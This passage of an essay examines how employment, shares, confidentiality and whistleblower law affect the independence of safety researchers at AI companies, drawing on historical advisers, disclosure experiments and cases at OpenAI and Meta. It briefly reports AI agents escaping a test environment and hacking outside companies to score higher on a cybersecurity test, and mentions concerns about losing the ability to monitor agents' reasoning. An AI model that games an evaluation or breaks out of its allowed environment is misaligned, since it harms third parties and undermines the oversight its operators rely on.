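Part-time advisers usually have a salary from elsewhere, but confidentiality can still keep them quiet. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argued in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) that the US government had sometimes silenced scientists by putting them on advisory boards whose reports stayed secret. In Van Evera's summary, the scientists gained access to official secrets and powerful people but lost their right to comment in public. This did no harm when the government took their advice, but when it ignored them, nobody outside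 heard their criticism.

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, served on President Nixon's Science Advisory Committee. In 1969 he led a review of the supersonic transport, a passenger aircraft that the government was paying to develop. The review was unfavourable, and the White House kept it confidential. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the aircraft, using only public information. Congress ended the funding in 1971.

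Garwin gave the aircraft's opponents technical arguments, and its supporters could not easily dismiss him. But environmental groups were also campaigning against its noise and pollution, and economists doubted that it would be profitable, so nobody can say how many votes he changed. His testimony may also have done harm. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, and many people believe that public dissent by its members was one of the reasons. If Garwin's testimony contributed, other advisers lost their access because of it, while he kept most of his and went on advising the government for decades.

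David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the British government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The government had moved cannabis into a more serious legal category against the council's advice. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt in October 2009, after the publication of a lecture in which Nutt criticised that decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Johnson said that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy.

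Several council members resigned in response. In 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers, and Nutt set up an independent committee on drugs. The dismissal probably contributed to both. But cannabis stayed in the stricter category. Nutt kept his university job, so he could risk speaking out and could carry on the same research afterwards. A full-time company researcher who lost her job could not continue any work that needed the company's unreleased models.

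### Resignations from OpenAI

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to attractive products. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team after he and Ilya Sutskever left, and said that co-founder John Schulman would lead future safety work. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. But he said in his announcement, as reported in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that he wanted to focus more deeply on that research and return to hands-on work.

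Others later left their safety roles. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists Lilian Weng, who led safety work and left in November 2024, and two successive heads of the team responsible for catastrophic risks, who moved to other work inside the company. These moves may reflect the loss of critics that Hirschman described, but some of these people had ordinary career reasons, and a departure doesn't reveal how much anyone had objected beforehand. Leike and Schulman also took their expertise to a competitor, which Obsolete notes was founded by former OpenAI safety staff, so the industry kept the knowledge that OpenAI lost.

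In June 2024, a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation for raising concerns. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The clearest change at OpenAI that spring was the end of its non-disparagement agreements. The resignations from OpenAI drew attention to the company, but they didn't save its superalignment team and may even have made the team easier to disband.

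Leaving also freed some people to do other work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the examples of Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting group and co-wrote the widely read report *AI 2027*, and Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. It also credits OpenAI's current employees with winning commitments from the company about its political activities, but gives no details. The page advertises career advice to people at AI companies, so it naturally features successes.

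Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. That December, eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reported accusations that the company was holding back its economic research to play down AI's negative effects, and that at least two staff had left as a result. An outsider would struggle to detect this kind of distortion because she can't compare the published studies with the unpublished ones. Cunningham's departure helped make the complaint public, but it doesn't show which findings OpenAI suppressed, if any, or that the company published more afterwards.

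He now works on AI capabilities and how to measure them at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to its staff page, *Tom Cunningham*. METR later investigated a serious security incident at OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that his inside knowledge helped.

### A letter and three dismissals

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. One copy has 1,171 signatures, and a day later Nolan (2026) reported slightly more in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

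Schulman, who signed the statement, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge. An employee who worries privately may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues disagree. Once she sees hundreds of their names, and knows they can see hers, she has less reason to fear being the only one. Signing together also makes it harder for a company to punish any one person.

But signing the letter was a much easier way to dissent than testifying, as Garwin did. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so junior staff were often agreeing with their own bosses. The letter blamed competition, which prevents each company from slowing down alone, and accused no company of wrongdoing, so someone could sign it without breaking Summers's rule.

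The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of an event a week earlier. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that this incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, so the pause can't be credited to the letter. Altman later said that companies might have to pace AI development.

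Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had allowed at least some form of embedded evaluators, which Altman had promised in September, and had proposed a measure of progress that might help with pacing. The signers may have made such steps easier by showing how much support the steps had among staff. The breach may also have made them easier, as may the executives' own opinions, which some executives had expressed by signing.

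In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter and that Wang had coined the term "pacing". Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. The Indian Express reproduces his post in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

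Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports a different account from OpenAI's research leaders, who said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They did not explain the breach further, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right.

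The firings could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak and colleagues argue that employees no longer know which contacts with outside experts are allowed, and people who are unsure will probably avoid even some contacts that are allowed. OpenAI responded by repeating its commitment to outside assessors and saying it was finalising contracts with them. That may have reassured some staff, but Altman had made the commitment before the firings, so the researchers' letter didn't prompt it.

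### Staying inside to raise an alarm

Some people argue that a worried researcher should join an AI company so that someone inside can warn the world at a critical moment. Joe Rogero, who advises engineers against working at these companies, raised three doubts about this plan in June 2025.

He expects companies to reserve their most important information for senior researchers, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. Some people with that access already say privately that they would blow the whistle, so a newcomer might add little. The cases at OpenAI partly support him. Korbak and Balesni had access to sensitive work, and Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and top executives, but both had worked on AI safety for years before they joined. The doubt about a newcomer's value applies much more strongly to a junior engineer than to someone whose job is to investigate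 incidents.

Rogero also thinks a whistleblower gets only one chance, because a company that can't legally fire her can still move her away from sensitive research. This is plausible for someone who takes confidential evidence to outsiders, but less true of internal objections, which Ball made repeatedly, or of joint letters. And if she has only one chance, she has a strong reason to save it for a more serious danger. That puts her back in the effectiveness trap, and she may wait until it is too late to warn anyone.

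His remaining doubt is about evidence. He expects no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, and he says that what alarms an expert may not convince a politician or the public. The events of 2026 suggest that this is the hardest of the three problems. The Hugging Face breach was easy to understand, but it had outside victims, so people would probably have learned of it without a whistleblower. The loss of monitoring that worried Korbak was gradual and technical. Insiders' warnings are most needed for dangers of that kind, which are also much harder to prove.

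The three doubts compound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tester has a 40% chance of seeing the crucial evidence, a 50% chance of speaking in time if she sees it, and a 30% chance of then persuading people who can act. Her warning then has a 6% chance of working. If a colleague would have succeeded without her half the time, her presence raises the chance of a successful warning by only 3 percentage points.

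Three points could still be worth a great deal if the danger is a catastrophe, so Rogero's doubts don't prove the plan is worthless. But she has to weigh that small chance against years of work that may help the company build more dangerous models. The plan is much more convincing as an extra benefit of a job worth doing anyway than as the only reason to take one. Before she starts, she could improve her odds by writing down what evidence would make her speak up and asking someone outside the company whether that evidence would persuade them.

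## Do disclosure, divestment and contract terms protect advice?

The tester doesn't have to accept the company's first offer. She could tell all her readers that the company pays her, turn down or sell the shares, and ask for the right to publish. These are the usual remedies for a conflict of interest, but the evidence that they work is weaker than their popularity suggests.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

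Disclosure is the least burdensome of these measures and upsets the fewest people. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call it the one constant across conflict-of-interest policies. It is meant to let listeners allow for an adviser's stake when they weigh the advice.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Eighty students estimated the value of six jars, each worth between $10 and $30, after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. Another 67 students examined the jars closely and gave the estimators written advice. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when their estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers were paid more for high guesses saw a note in large bold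 type explaining how the adviser was paid, and the others did not.

The advisers also privately wrote down their own best estimates and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which has the same title as the article, gives the averages.

| | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
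| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by about $3 when it wasn't disclosed and by about $7 when it was. Estimators who saw the disclosure moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, but the advice had risen by about $4. They made larger errors and probably earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

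Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice and wanted to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

The jars were a flawed test because nearly everyone undervalued them. The average jar held $18.16, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but Cain still found that disclosure affected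 both sides' earnings much as it had with the jars.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still shifted towards the suggestions.

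### Pressure to follow the advice

A listener may also distrust advice and follow it anyway. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired 120 advisers with 120 strangers who had to choose between two lotteries. Almost everyone in a pilot test preferred lottery A, but in most pairs the adviser won a prize only if the stranger chose lottery B. When the adviser kept quiet about this, 42% of strangers chose B, compared with 76% when the adviser had to disclose it.

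People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down, since both now knew what a refusal would cost the adviser. Sah and colleagues compare this to being approached by a beggar. When they repeated the experiment with a top prize of $50, the figures were 30% without disclosure and 75% with it.

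Advisers who disclosed the conflict recommended B at least as often as those who didn't, but those who recommended B rated their own advice as more honest if they had disclosed. Advisers whose partners chose B could then pick either lottery for themselves. Among them, 62% of those who had disclosed picked A, the lottery they had mostly steered their partners away from, compared with 33% of those who hadn't.

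The pressure was weaker when the warning came from someone else. In another experiment, 75% of people chose B after the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53% after they read about it privately in their instructions. Sah and colleagues also found less pressure when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A government agency that takes advice from company scientists could therefore collect their declarations of interest itself, circulate them before the meeting, and decide after the scientists have left.

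Later work has qualified these results in both directions. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found, in medical scenarios and a field experiment, that people also felt pressure to follow advice because they worried that rejecting it would look like an accusation. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive, though this effect shrank when they stopped to think about the disclosure. Readers of an AI paper could easily make the same mistake, because "the author works at Anthropic" discloses a conflict of interest but also suggests expertise.

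Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, particularly when combined with feedback, penalties or professional norms. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that these results carry over to real life because, they argue, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A safety researcher who has sincerely come to believe that a model is safe isn't lying, so her listeners would not see signs of deliberate deception.

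Competition may protect listeners better than disclosure does. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that disclosure rules may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, and can make matters worse. But reputations form only if people eventually learn who was right, as they can by counting the coins in a jar. A company that releases a model after a reassuring report may never learn how close it came to a disaster.

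The tester still has good reason to disclose her employer. Readers who know about it can look for a second opinion, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not have measured industry ties in social media research without some record of them. But she shouldn't assume that a line at the bottom of her report takes care of the bias. Disclosure has no effect inside the company, where her manager already knows who pays her and probably holds shares himself.

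### What a listener can recover

Even if the listener knows about the bias and tries hard to correct for it, how much of the truth he can recover depends on whether the adviser is honest.

An honest adviser reports what she believes, so a listener who knows her bias, b, can add it back, leaving only her variance of 36. If he is unsure of b, his uncertainty adds to the expected error. For example, if he correctly believes that b is equally likely to be 0 or 10, he adds 5. His correction is then always 5 points off, so the expected squared error is 36 + 25 = 61. That is lower than the 86 he would get without any correction and the outsider's 100.

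A strategic adviser chooses what to report for its effect on the manager. If he adds 5 points to whatever she reports, she will report 5 points less. He can respond by adding 10, and she can then take off another 5, so he can't believe any exact number she gives.

She can still tell him the danger in broad categories, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Let the true danger m be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows m exactly, and the manager knows only the range. He wants to act on m, while she wants him to act as though the danger were m − a. Each loses the square of the distance between his action and the one they wanted.

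She divides the range into intervals and reports only which one contains m, and he acts on its midpoint. For her report to be truthful, she must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports whenever m falls exactly on a boundary. So her preferred action there, the boundary minus a, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Working this through makes each interval narrower than the one below it by 4a. The top interval must still have some width, and Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives a condition for this that limits the number of intervals, p:

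2a × p(p − 1) < 1

If a is 1/20, then p(p − 1) must be below 10, so she can use at most three distinct messages. If a is 1/4 or more, p(p − 1) must be below 2, so she can use only one. She would send that message whatever the truth was, so the manager would learn nothing from it.

On the tester's scale of 0 to 100, a bias of 1/20 is 5 points, and the three messages are as follows.

| True danger | Message | Manager acts on |
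|---|---|---|
| 0 to 53 | Low | 27 |
| 53 to 87 | Medium | 70 |
| 87 to 100 | High | 93 |

If the danger is 60, she would like him to act on 55. "Medium" makes him act on 70, which is 15 points too high for her, but "low" would make him act on 27, which is 28 points too low. She therefore truthfully says "medium". Because her answers are so coarse, the manager typically misses by about 13 points, although she knows the danger exactly. With no advice he would miss by about 29. If an honest adviser had the same 5-point bias and the manager knew its size, his error would be zero.

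In the experiments reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), advisers revealed less as their interests moved away from the listener's, as the theory predicts, but they revealed somewhat more overall than it predicts. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews versions of the theory with different assumptions, such as that lying carries a penalty, or that some advisers always tell the truth and the others want to be mistaken for them. In these versions, advisers can sometimes reveal everything. The original model also assumes that the listener can't check what he hears. If the tester publishes her methods and data and an outsider can rerun the test, she has much less room to slant the result.

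The tester is probably closer to the honest adviser. Most of the negotiating agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments seem to have believed their own slanted estimates. But to correct for an honest adviser's bias, the listener needs to know how large it is, and nobody knows that, including the adviser. Reducing the bias would be better.

### Selling the shares or refusing them

A US criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive-branch employees from taking a substantial part in a particular matter that would affect their financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. It also applies when an employee is negotiating for a job with a company that the matter would affect. An official who owns shares in a company whose model their office is testing generally has to sell the shares, stay out of the test or obtain a waiver. Regulations exempt small holdings and diversified funds,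 and officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains.

AI companies do roughly the opposite, and pay the people who test their models partly in shares. The tester couldn't remove this conflict of interest by staying out of decisions that affect the share price, because making those decisions is her job. She would have to refuse the shares or sell them.

Commenters on Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 post about joining Anthropic mainly disputed whether safety researchers should hold equity in their employer. One asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, and thought that someone helping to specify Claude's character should make sure he wouldn't lose a huge sum if he concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe. The commenter would also have preferred Carlsmith to sell the shares he already owned in other AI-related companies, but thought the new equity was a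 more extreme conflict because staff have far more influence over their own employer's value.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Equity could bias his beliefs, and even if he saw the facts clearly, it could give him a reason to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He granted that refusing the equity would solve much of this problem, though a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

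He accepted it anyway, for now, partly for his family's security and partly to donate. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Companies could pay all their staff in cash, or only safety staff, at the same total value. If neither happened, safety researchers who gave up their equity would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more powerful. He worried that this would put off good researchers who care about both safety and money.

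That is a fair objection to expecting everyone to make the sacrifice, but a weaker defence of one person's choice not to, especially if that person has unusual influence over how a company judges danger. Another commenter made this point, and cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about other employees doing so.

One commenter suggested that people might take a warning more seriously if it came from someone who would lose money by it. Another replied that this works only inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that a delay will cost her as much as it costs them. Outsiders often can't tell what is in the company's interest, and many think that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they find an adviser with no shares easier to believe.

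A commenter recalled an earlier argument that having all your friends and colleagues believe something probably compromises your judgement more than equity does. This may well be true, but the commenter still thought people should refuse the equity.

The tester's calculation supports that conclusion. If her shares lowered her estimates by 3 points and nothing else biased them, her squared error would be 36 + 9 = 45, so the shares would hardly matter. But if her colleagues already lower her estimates by 8 points, the shares raise her squared error from 100 to 157, which makes her advice worse than the manager's own estimate. The error from bias grows with the square of the total bias, so a small bias does more harm when there is already a large one in the same direction. People who believe that their colleagues have biased them therefore have more reason to give up their shares.

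Pledging the shares to charity is a popular compromise. One employee in the discussion had made a legally binding pledge to give away half, and said the company adds three dollars for every dollar early employees give, up to half their equity. A pledge makes it harder to accuse someone of greed, but it doesn't remove the bias, because a person who cares about her charity still wants the shares to go up. With the match, the charity may stand to lose four times as much as she gave. She may even find it easier to defend a profitable decision when the profits will save lives.

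Selling shares works better, but it happens late, because an employee has to wait for them to vest and then for permission to sell, and she is interpreting evidence all that time. 80,000 Hours notes that some people stay longer than they think they should because their pay rewards staying. The tester can best avoid this by asking for cash instead of shares before she signs. She would still have the salary, the colleagues and the hope of promotion, just as federal officials who sell all their holdings keep their old friends and opinions.

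### Permission to speak

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith secured the freedom to write without its approval on any subject except his work there. He agreed to keep the company's communications staff informally updated about AI-related writing he plans. He doesn't consider himself obliged to defend Anthropic, or to object publicly each time he disagrees with it. If he can't do roughly the writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

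These are better terms than many employees get, but they give him the most freedom on the subjects where his job adds least to what he can say. He could have written about the general dangers of AI without joining the company, but he needs approval to write about what he learns there about how it trains Claude's character and what goes wrong. He also describes the terms as expectations that he and the company settled on, which a later manager might interpret differently. Equivalent terms for the tester would let her write essays about AI risk but let the company decide whether anyone saw her test results, so she should negotiate over the results first.

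Contracts can also restrict people after they leave. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which for some was most of what they owned. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was staying silent to keep their equity. When OpenAI ended the practice, it said it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former staff from the agreements.

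Anthropic has faced this criticism as well as OpenAI. Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic. 80,000 Hours warns that a company could still press former staff not to act against its interests. Someone without shares is harder to press, so refusing equity protects what the tester can say as well as what she believes. If she keeps her shares, a promise in her contract that nobody can cancel them once they vest would give her some of the same protection.

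### Whistleblower law

A contract binds only the company that signs it, and the tester may have little bargaining power. Legislators can set minimum protections for everyone, but whistleblower laws have mostly protected people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. Such laws do little to help someone who discovers a danger that no law forbids.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further for developers of the most advanced models. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and certain colleagues with the power to investigate. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what the company is doing about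 the report.

The protection covers an employee only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The tester would have a good case if she found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and her managers hid it, but a poor one if she thought the danger was 60 and the company published 50. Gradual, technical dangers would be especially hard to describe as specific and substantial.

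The act also protects her only if she tells certain people. The list doesn't include journalists, and it doesn't obviously include private nonprofits such as METR, so the act might not have covered Tomek Korbak's communications with METR before OpenAI fired him. It would be more likely to protect the warnings he says he gave inside the company, if they met its standard, though he might have to sue to prove that they were why he lost his job. Congress could also override SB 53, a state law, with national rules.

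### What each safeguard leaves

The safeguards protect very unevenly against changed beliefs, silence and a biased choice of questions.

| Safeguard | Changed beliefs | Silence | Choice of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warns listeners, who usually correct too little | Doesn't reveal what she left out | No effect |
| Refusing or selling shares | Removes one cause and leaves colleagues, salary and career | Makes speaking and leaving cheaper | Leaves the company in charge of her work |
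| Right to publish | Lets others check her results | Protects whatever the terms cover | Helps only with work she does outside her assignments |
| Whistleblower law | No effect | Protects reports of grave dangers to certain people | No effect |

The nearly empty right-hand column is a serious gap. Even if the company-funded scientists in Holman and Bruner's model had declared every payment, owned no shares and published every result, their field would still have gone wrong in the same way. The safeguards also don't address whom the company chooses to hire.

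The tester could also try to negotiate for a fifth of her time and a fixed amount of computing power for tests she chooses, with the right to publish whatever she finds. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team shows how such a clause can fail, so hers should specify how the amount is measured and when she receives it. A company might refuse for ordinary commercial reasons, but she would still learn something from asking, because a company that wants her reputation more than her findings has little reason to fund tests it would rather nobody ran.

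## Can a researcher have access without joining?

The tester could also turn the job down and ask the company for only the access she wants. An employee gets models, computing power, information and managers who will listen, along with a contract, a salary and new colleagues. A company can grant each of these separately. AI companies already restrict what many of their staff can see, so they know how to give someone one kind of access without the others.

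A 2026 proposal would have more researchers become partial insiders. Someone who thinks a project suits only employees should first ask which features of the job make it so, then look for ways to get them without taking the job.

A researcher can also face some constraints without others. Constraints can be formal, such as a confidentiality agreement; financial, such as shares; or social, such as the awkwardness of criticising friends. An outside evaluator may accept strict confidentiality but own no shares. A former employee may have shares and close friends at the company but no access.

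### Listing what a project needs

Suppose the tester wants to know whether safety training removes a model's dangerous behaviour or only suppresses it in situations that resemble a test. She can list which parts of an employee's position this project needs.

| Part of the position | What she asks for or accepts | What she can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The versions from before and after safety training, through a connection that lets her send questions | A copy of either model |
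| Resources | Credit for 50,000 questions and a higher limit on how fast she can send them | The company's research computers |
| Information | A description of the behaviour that the training rewarded | Customer data and plans for future models |
| Decision-makers | One safety manager who agrees to answer her report in writing | A say in the release |
| Formal constraints | A delay of up to 60 days, and removal of details that would help criminals | Company approval of her conclusions |
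| Financial constraints | None, because a grant pays for her time | A salary, fees or shares |
| Social constraints | A few meetings with staff | A desk among them |

A researcher could first run her experiment on a model that anyone can download, then ask the company to let her repeat it on its own model. The first result would give the company some evidence that she is worth the trouble, and she would still have that result if the company refused. The proposal advises against promising not to criticise the company in exchange for access, because people overestimate how often open criticism blocks access, and the freedom to criticise may be a partial insider's main advantage over an employee.

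Some projects won't fit on such a list. If she wanted to change how the company trains its next model, she would probably need the job. Each outsider with access is another person who could leak a secret, so the company may demand security that a lone academic can't provide.

The calculation about the manager's advisers can also be used to compare partial access with employment, at least roughly. Suppose partial access gives the researcher a standard error of 7 and a bias of 2 points, and the manager adopts her estimate 20% of the time (all invented figures). Her squared error is 49 + 4 = 53, and her expected gain is 0.2 × (144 − 53) = 18.2. As an employee she would gain 24.9 if her bias were 5 points, but only 13.2 if it were 8. The job does more good than partial access if it biases her by less than about 6.9 points.

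### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, and a group of academics set out to measure how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. The academics couldn't have done this alone, because only the company could change what thousands of users saw. In one experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, the team randomly chose some to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote.

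CITAP, a research centre with a member on the team, reports in *The 2020 election on Facebook* that 17 outside researchers worked with Meta to define the questions and design the studies. But Meta had the stronger position. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that both academic leaders already had ties to Meta, could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing programme, and needed Meta's approval for every experimental design. Meta also held the data, and its employees ran the analyses on the raw user records.

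The academics did secure some real protections. Meta did not pay them, and says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that they had full independence throughout. The researchers said they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. They also published their analysis plans in advance, and an independent observer, the communications scholar Michael Wagner, watched the work and could comment on it publicly.

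Wagner assessed the project in *Science* in 2023, when the first papers appeared. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes him as calling the work rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. He still argued that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". They could interpret the results freely, but Meta had decided beforehand which experiments could take place. He held this view even though he found Meta had mostly kept its promises, as University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports.

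He also saw signs that commercial interests affected the timing. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first, which meant the public would hear the reassuring results before the rest. This order suited Meta, whose post about the first papers quoted Wagner's accurate statement that the changes to people's feeds "did not reduce polarization".

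### The dispute over the news feed

It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the study was running. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call these measures secret and compare them to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. They say the measures reduced harmful content during the study, and that the journals' reviewers could not allow for this because nobody had told them.

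One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed posts in chronological order. The team assigned people to the feeds at random, so the comparison can be sound for that autumn. But if the temporary measures made the usual feed less harmful that autumn, the study would understate the harm the feed does in an ordinary month.

The academics have a reasonable defence. The paper's title says it is about an election campaign, so they didn't claim to have measured the feed at all times. Meta also had reasons unrelated to the study to restrict harmful content before a tense election. This defence justifies the results better than it justifies the failure to disclose Meta's measures. If Meta never told the academics about the measures, they couldn't have warned readers, even with the right to write the conclusions.

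Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to the statistics. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015. The researchers then corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, which raised the p-value to 0.076. This was above the usual limit of 0.05, so they did not count the effect as significant. Meta's own papers on the benefits of Facebook had used more lenient standards, under which this result would have counted.

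The correction is good practice in a study with many outcomes, so it isn't evidence that Meta corrupted this one. But if researchers apply a strict standard to harms and a lenient one to benefits, the benefits will look better established across the research on Meta as a whole, even when every paper follows a respectable method.

### What to ask before collaborating

Bak-Coleman and Jevin West, who also worked on the 2026 survey of industry ties in journal articles, wrote the 2025 paper with two colleagues. It explains how companies shape outside research without faking anything. Companies can publish only the internal studies whose results they like. They can choose a study design that is unlikely to find harm, such as taking people off a platform for a few weeks when the harm may build up over years. They can also fund research that blames users for problems the product's design helps cause.

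A company can influence outside researchers more easily when it controls their data. Academics who joined Social Science One, an earlier Meta programme, waited almost two years for their data. After they had published several papers, someone discovered that the data set was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had done this on purpose, but they note that academics had no other data to check Meta's against. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

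Companies can also choose what a collaboration can find. In a current project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, Meta is giving four academic teams data about teenagers on its platform. The teams cannot ask which posts the teenagers saw. In its own research, Meta had found that posts close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Without that information, the academic teams couldn't detect this kind of harm.

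Bak-Coleman and colleagues call a project "performative collaboration" when a company sets it up mainly for its own purposes, such as good publicity. They don't want academics to stop working with companies, since some data is available no other way. They suggest that academics first consider whether the company could answer the research question itself, or already has. If so, the academic should wonder why the company wants her involved.

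The tester could ask their other questions almost unchanged. Do the terms of access rule out the designs most likely to reveal a problem? Will the company see the results early enough to end the project if it dislikes them? If it processes the data before she gets it, how would she notice a mistake? What can she publish so that critics can check her work? She should ask these before signing, while she can still change the terms or decline.

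The paper's argument relies on examples, mostly of things that went wrong. It doesn't show how often companies behave this way, or how often the academics involved reached a false conclusion. But the questions take little effort to ask, and a company with nothing to hide should be able to answer most of them.

### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

A similar problem arose in AI research over FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for measuring what AI models can do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not say so publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had scored about 2% or less.

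OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that Epoch was holding back some problems OpenAI had not seen. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

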